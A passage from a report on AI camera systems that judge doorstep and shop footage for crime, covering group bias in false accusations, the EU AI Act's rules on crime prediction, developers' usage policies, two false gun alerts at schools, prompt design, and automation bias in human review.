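| Accusatory prompt | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Evaluative prompt | 9% | 6% | 3 points |

With the evaluative prompt, the model flags fewer innocent people in both groups, and the gap between the groups shrinks by more than half in percentage points. But an innocent person from group A is still 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as one from group B, compared with 1.7 times before. Most of the improvement comes from the model flagging fewer people overall, and hardly any from treating the groups more alike. Reporting only the gap in percentage points would make the new wording look fairer than it is.

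The staged thefts would help explain any remaining gap, because researchers could use them to calculate the model's criterion (how readily it accuses) and d′ (how well it tells guilty from innocent) for each group. If dim footage shows less detail on dark skin, for example, better lighting might raise a low d′ without changing a low criterion.

The test would need several versions of each prompt, because two equally neutral questions can produce different answers. Researchers would also have to count refusals separately for each group, since image models have refused requests about some groups far more often than others. They would need about 1,300 innocent clips in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference between the gaps in the table, if every judgement came from a separate clip. Using the same clips for both prompts would reduce that number,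 but ten scenes would still be far too few.

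## Refusing, describing or judging: law, developers' rules and design

If camera software will sometimes accuse innocent people, its developer can have the model refuse to give a verdict, describe the scene and leave the verdict to a person, or judge the scene against stated criteria. European law prohibits some verdicts and the big AI companies forbid a few more, but both leave most of the choice to the developer.

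### The European ban on predicting crime

The most specific rule is Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 42*) ties the ban to the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people on what they actually do, not on predictions from their nationality, debts or type of car.

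Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), the ban mainly concerns crimes that someone may commit in future or be committing now, including attempts and preparation. It applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as specialised software. Research before a product reaches the market is exempt, so scientists may train a program to sort "criminal" faces from others. A police force that used such a program to pick out likely offenders would probably break the law.

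The word "solely" makes the rule harder to apply to video than to a photograph of a face. A doorbell clip nearly always shows some conduct, if only standing and leaving, and a developer can claim that the model took it into account. The European Commission requires any such additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and an audit could test whether it was. In the doorbell study by Jain and colleagues, Claude recommended calling the police almost as often for clips without a crime as for clips with one, so the conduct can't have had much influence on its advice. But the strongest influence they found was darkness, which isn't a personal characteristic, so advice can be close to arbitrary without breaking the rule.

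Two other passages in the guidelines are relevant to prompts. Under the first, applying a general profile of offenders, built from past crimes, to a particular person counts as profiling. The list of burglary signs in VADTree's prompt, which includes dark clothes and backpacks, comes close to such a profile, although a language model wrote it and nobody derived it from police records. The second allows crime forecasts for a district, but if a system uses the district's score to assess a person, the Commission treats this as an assessment of that person.

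The ban has an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" linked to the crime. Read literally, this doesn't cover a camera that raises the first suspicion, because nobody has assessed anything yet. The Commission's examples are broader and include a system that picks out dangerous behaviour in a crowd, provided that a person meaningfully reviews the result before anyone acts. The reviewer presumably has to watch the footage, because a model's statement that "He put the householder's post in his bag" counts as a verifiable fact only once somebody has checked it.

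It is unclear how much difference the ban has made. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced enforcement action over the Act's prohibited practices.

### High-risk duties and the five questions

Systems that the ban doesn't cover may still count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight, data governance and transparency. High-risk police systems include those that assess a person's risk of offending and those that profile suspects. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervision weren't ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must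 comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that installs a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without having to meet these duties.

According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples, software that detects unusual behaviour or movements, such as running, raised arms or a fighting stance, is outside the high-risk category for policing if it assesses whether behaviour may be unlawful without identifying the person. Software that detects objects such as weapons or stolen goods is also outside the category.

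The table applies these rules to the five doorstep questions, assuming a police force asks them. The results are this report's own interpretation, which no court has tested.

| Question | Banned? | High-risk from December 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe what happens." | No | Probably not |
| "Is a crime happening?" | Not if the answer rests on conduct | Probably not, if nobody is identified |
| "Is this person a criminal?" | Yes, if it predicts offending from appearance alone | Probably, if it assesses the person's risk of offending |
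| "Should the police be called?" | Not if the answer rests on conduct | Probably not, though ranking emergency calls is high-risk under a separate heading |
| "What is this thief taking?" | No | Probably not |

Neither rule covers the most accusatory question, which asks what a thief is taking, because it doesn't ask for anyone's risk of offending. The Act regulates a system's purpose and the basis for its answers, and has little to do with wording. A polite request to estimate how well a visitor fits the profile of a burglar would be much more likely to fall under the rules.

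The exclusion for unusual behaviour also seems too broad. Officers can stop a person because of an alert without knowing their name, and the fairness problems with darkness, clothing and "usual" behaviour arise whether or not the person is identified. VERA's learned questions are about this kind of thing, so they would probably fall outside the police category.

A change in the 2026 regulation lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, even if the system isn't high-risk. This should help with fairness because it removes a legal obstacle to counting false accusations by group.

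### Shops and householders

It is unclear whether the ban covers a shop that looks for thieves for itself. The European Commission says the ban can reach private companies that act for the police, exercise public powers or have a legal duty to assess crime risks, as banks do for money laundering. It doesn't cover companies that assess customers in the ordinary course of business to protect their own interests, where the link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary". That exception may not apply to a shoplifting detector, because its purpose is to find crime. The question may never matter in practice, because a detector that reacts to hands and bags doesn't rely solely on profiling.

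Householders have hardly any duties under the Act. In one of the Commission's examples, a person who uses facial recognition to monitor the entrance to their home is exempt, even if they have to pass footage to the police. The company that sells the camera isn't exempt, so it can't market a banned system to householders.

Data-protection law still applies, and courts have enforced it against people with cameras. In the Ryneš case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covers a home camera that also films the street, because such filming is not a purely household activity. The man had installed the camera because someone had been breaking his windows, and his recording led the police to two suspects. The court accepted that the law could allow filming for such reasons. In 2021 an English county court found that a man's doorbell and security cameras had breached data-protection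 law, partly because they picked up his neighbour's conversations well beyond his property.

Anyone who passes an accusation on also risks a defamation claim. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. One reason was that the journalist had been warned about errors and didn't believe the answer. That reasoning would do little to help a householder who posts the doorstep clip in a neighbourhood group under the caption "thief", because the neighbours have seen no warning and many of them will believe the caption.

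### What the developers forbid

OpenAI's 2023 safety report on GPT-4V, its first widely available model that accepted pictures, used the term "ungrounded inference" for a conclusion that neither the picture nor the user's text justifies. The company trained the model to refuse requests for some of these inferences. The 2024 report on GPT-4o applied the idea to voices and listed criminal history among the things that the model shouldn't infer from how someone sounds. The category is useful for the doorstep video, where the frames support "he is holding papers" but not "he is a criminal".

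The companies' rules for customers are less consistent. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists crime predictions "based solely on profiling" or personality traits among the forbidden uses, so it repeats the law's narrow wording and leaves the same gaps. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy goes further, at least as written, and prohibits predictive policing and decisions in criminal justice, such as those on parole. Google's policy, as revised in December 2024, bars customers from using its models without human supervision to make automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in sensitive areas.

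None of these three policies clearly forbids a householder to ask whether a visitor is stealing. That seems right to me as a matter of policy-making,

 because a ban that broad would also stop someone from asking whether a person on the screen is being attacked. It does mean that the wording of the question, the handling of doubt and the step from answer to alert are left to whoever builds the product.

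### Two false gun alerts

On 20 October 2025, a camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student as carrying a gun when he was holding a crisp packet. Police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

The detector made the first mistake, but the school district's safety team looked at the images, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called in more police, and the student ended up in handcuffs. Human review had caught the mistake, but the correction didn't reach the person who acted on the alert.

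In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after another company's system mistook a student's clarinet for a rifle. That company has people check every image before it sends an alert, but the check failed. The company defended the alert by saying it was better to be cautious. This argument has the same weakness as the one in GPT-4's answer about the doorstep, because it leaves out the harm an armed response can do to the student.

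Both systems detect objects and don't judge whether anyone is a criminal. Police software that did the same would fall outside the high-risk category under the Commission's examples. But a teenager was handcuffed because a system applied the neutral label "gun", so rewording a prompt can't prevent this kind of harm.

### When refusal makes sense

If a householder asks whether the visitor is the criminal type, a model that refuses to answer withholds no information, because no footage could answer the question.

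Questions about acts are different, because someone who sends in a clip and asks whether a person is being beaten may need an answer within seconds, and a refusal protects nobody. Refusals have also been a poor guide to which questions are dangerous. Given the same doorbell clips, GPT-4 refused far more often when asked about calling the police than when asked about a crime, and image models' refusals have been just as uneven across racial groups. A householder who gets a refusal can also ask again in milder words.

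Developers have to decide how their product handles a refusal. Paza, the shoplifting detector, searches each reply for a verdict in a fixed format, and Yagersew adds a fallback that searches for keywords if a model doesn't follow the format. A refusal such as "I can't confirm that this person is stealing" doesn't follow the format, and a careless keyword search could classify it as an accusation because it contains the words "this person is stealing". It is unclear whether Paza's search would make this mistake, but any developer who relies on a keyword search should test it on refusals.

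A sensible compromise is for the model to refuse to judge whether the visitor is a criminal but still describe what the visitor does.

### Description first

Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, built a detector based on this idea. For each person or object, or pair of them close together, the software cuts out the same region from two frames about a second apart. The researchers ask the model to briefly describe what they are doing, and never ask it whether anything is wrong.

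The software first does this for ordinary footage from one camera and converts each description into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings end up close together. It stores a description only if it differs enough from those it already has. When new footage arrives, the score is

anomaly score = 1 − similarity to the closest stored description.

Suppose the doorbell has stored "a person is waiting at the door". If the new description is "a person is standing at the door reading papers" and the similarity is 0.85, the score is 0.15. (These numbers are invented.)

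The main advantage is that the camera's own history defines what is normal. Mumcu and colleagues give the example of a boxing gym, where a model that relies on general knowledge would treat every bout as a fight. Likewise, at a house where couriers come at midnight, the software would stop flagging them. The software keeps only one copy of similar descriptions, so a one-time visit counts as just as normal as a daily one. This protects people with unusual habits, but it would also keep the software from flagging a burglar whose first visit was in the training footage.

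The method still depends on the model's choice of words. If the model writes "a person is lurking by the door with someone else's mail", the similarity might drop to 0.55 and the score would triple to 0.45, although the visitor did nothing different. The word "lurking" implies a judgement about the person's intentions. GPT-4 made a similar judgement when it took the visitor's papers for someone else's post.

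A high score also means only that the scene is new to this camera. A midwife's first visit at three in the morning would probably score high. If the householder's phone then shows "unusual activity" without the description, most of the benefit is lost.

### Judgement against stated criteria

If the model only describes what it sees, the householder still has to read a description of every clip, which is the work they bought the software to avoid. The alternative is to let the model judge only whether something visible happened.

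Paza's prompt is a commercial attempt at this. Yagersew deliberately avoids asking whether the person is stealing, and instead lists acts such as putting items into pockets or bags, tucking them under clothing or hiding them behind the body. This is much better than asking about theft, because a shopkeeper can check the clip against the list. But the list also includes moving items from a shelf towards the body, which most people do whenever they pick something up. Yagersew also tells the model that someone may have concealed an item if it is visible in an early frame and missing from a later one. The customer may have put it back, but the published description of the prompt does not include that possibility.

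The prompt's "uncertain" verdict, for confidence between 30% and 70%, gives the customer little protection because it triggers an alert too. Suppose a model judges 1,000 clips of innocent people and answers "yes" for 20, "uncertain" for 80 and "no" for the rest. If "uncertain" triggers an alert, the system flags 100 of these clips instead of 20. Yagersew's test also counts "uncertain" verdicts as detections, so readers can't tell how many of the six false alarms came from them.

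Known error rates are the hardest requirement to meet. Six false alarms in 83 innocent clips is a rate of 7%, but with so few clips the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 15%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 innocent clips with no false alarms, and those clips have to resemble what the camera will record.

Wang and colleagues warn of "scoring-interface bias", meaning that a verdict can depend on how the instruction divides up and describes anomalies as well as on the footage. They deal with one source of it, the order of the answers, by asking every question twice with the two answers swapped and averaging the scores. Suppose the evidence for "abnormal" is −0.4, which favours the visitor, but the model adds 1 point to whichever answer comes second. With "abnormal" second, the score is −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, and the visitor looks suspicious. With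 "abnormal" first, it is −0.4 − 1 = −1.4. Averaging the two scores removes the effect of order and gives −0.4 again.

Their follow-up questions are less even-handed. If the first answer leans towards "abnormal" with strength q, the follow-ups change it to

q × (1 + 0.75 × E),

where E runs from −1 (they all point away from an incident) to 1. Even at E = −1, a quarter of the original suspicion remains, so a first impression of 2 falls to 0.5 but never to zero. That may suit a system that ranks moments of video, which is what Wang and colleagues test. In a system that accuses people, a good innocent explanation should be able to cancel the suspicion completely.

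### The doorstep request, rewritten

Here is how a developer might put these ideas together for the visitor with the papers:

1. "These frames come from a camera above a front door, in time order. List what each person visibly does, and in which frame."
2. "Does anyone take something from the doorstep? Does anyone try to open or force a door or window? Does anyone hit or threaten another person? Answer yes, no or unclear for each."
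3. "For each yes or unclear, give the most likely innocent explanation, and say what information would settle the matter."
4. "Do not judge whether anyone is a criminal. Do not take clothing, skin colour, age or the time of day as signs of wrongdoing."

For a "yes" answer, the software would send the householder an alert with the description and the innocent explanation. It would store an "unclear" answer without sending an alert, except on the question about violence, because missing an attack is much worse than checking the phone needlessly.

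For the visitor, a good answer would be that a person stands at the door, looks at some papers and leaves, followed by "no" to all three questions. If the frames are too dark to show whether the papers came out of the letterbox, the first answer should be "unclear", and the householder can find out by checking the post.

Some parts of this request have more behind them than others.

| Part of the request | Evidence |
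|---|---|
| No "unfamiliar person", no stated suspicion | Fairly good for text and still pictures, where a user's claims sway models; weaker for video, and untested on accusations of crime |
| Separate questions about visible acts | Wang and colleagues' full system lost no AUC with them; nobody has counted the false accusations |
| An "unclear" option | Finer answers helped Song and Lee's models rank clips; the effect on innocent people is unknown |
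| An innocent explanation | The defence-lawyer role and reasoning through the opposite assumption helped with written material, the first mainly by making models more cautious |
| Ignoring clothing, skin colour and so on | Weak; group differences persisted in the emergency-call audit despite an instruction to consider only what had happened |

The last instruction is easy to add and worth keeping, but a developer shouldn't rely on it. Nobody seems to have tested the whole request, and its parts might interfere with each other. For instance, a model that has to find an innocent explanation might find one even for real burglaries.

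### Does a person correct the flag?

European law emphasizes human review. For high-risk systems, the European Commission expects reviewers to have the training and authority to question the output and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It also cites a 2022 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on screening air passengers. The court required a person to check every positive match individually, by non-automated means and against objective criteria, to find false positives and prevent discrimination.

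Experiments suggest that reviewers often fall short of this. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%. These specialists could see the image that contradicted the suggestion, so a shop guard with a grainy clip and a queue of alerts is unlikely to do better.

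People also take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that participants with an automated aid noticed only 59% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while participants without the aid noticed 97%. A guard who trusts the software may stop watching the customers it doesn't flag.

Neither experiment involved crime or surveillance footage, so their effect sizes may not apply here. But even moderate deference would lead guards in a shop to stop many innocent customers. In the earlier example of 10,000 clips, the model wrongly flagged 495 innocent customers. A guard who clears nine out of ten of them would still stop about 50, and one who clears half would stop about 248.

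A shop could make the guard less likely to defer to the model by showing them the clip before the model's verdict and having them write down what they see. It could also mix clips of customers known to be innocent into the alerts and count how often the guard clears them. This would measure the error rate of the guard and the model together, which is the rate that matters to the customer. As the school in Baltimore County found, whoever clears an alert also needs a reliable way to tell everyone who received it.
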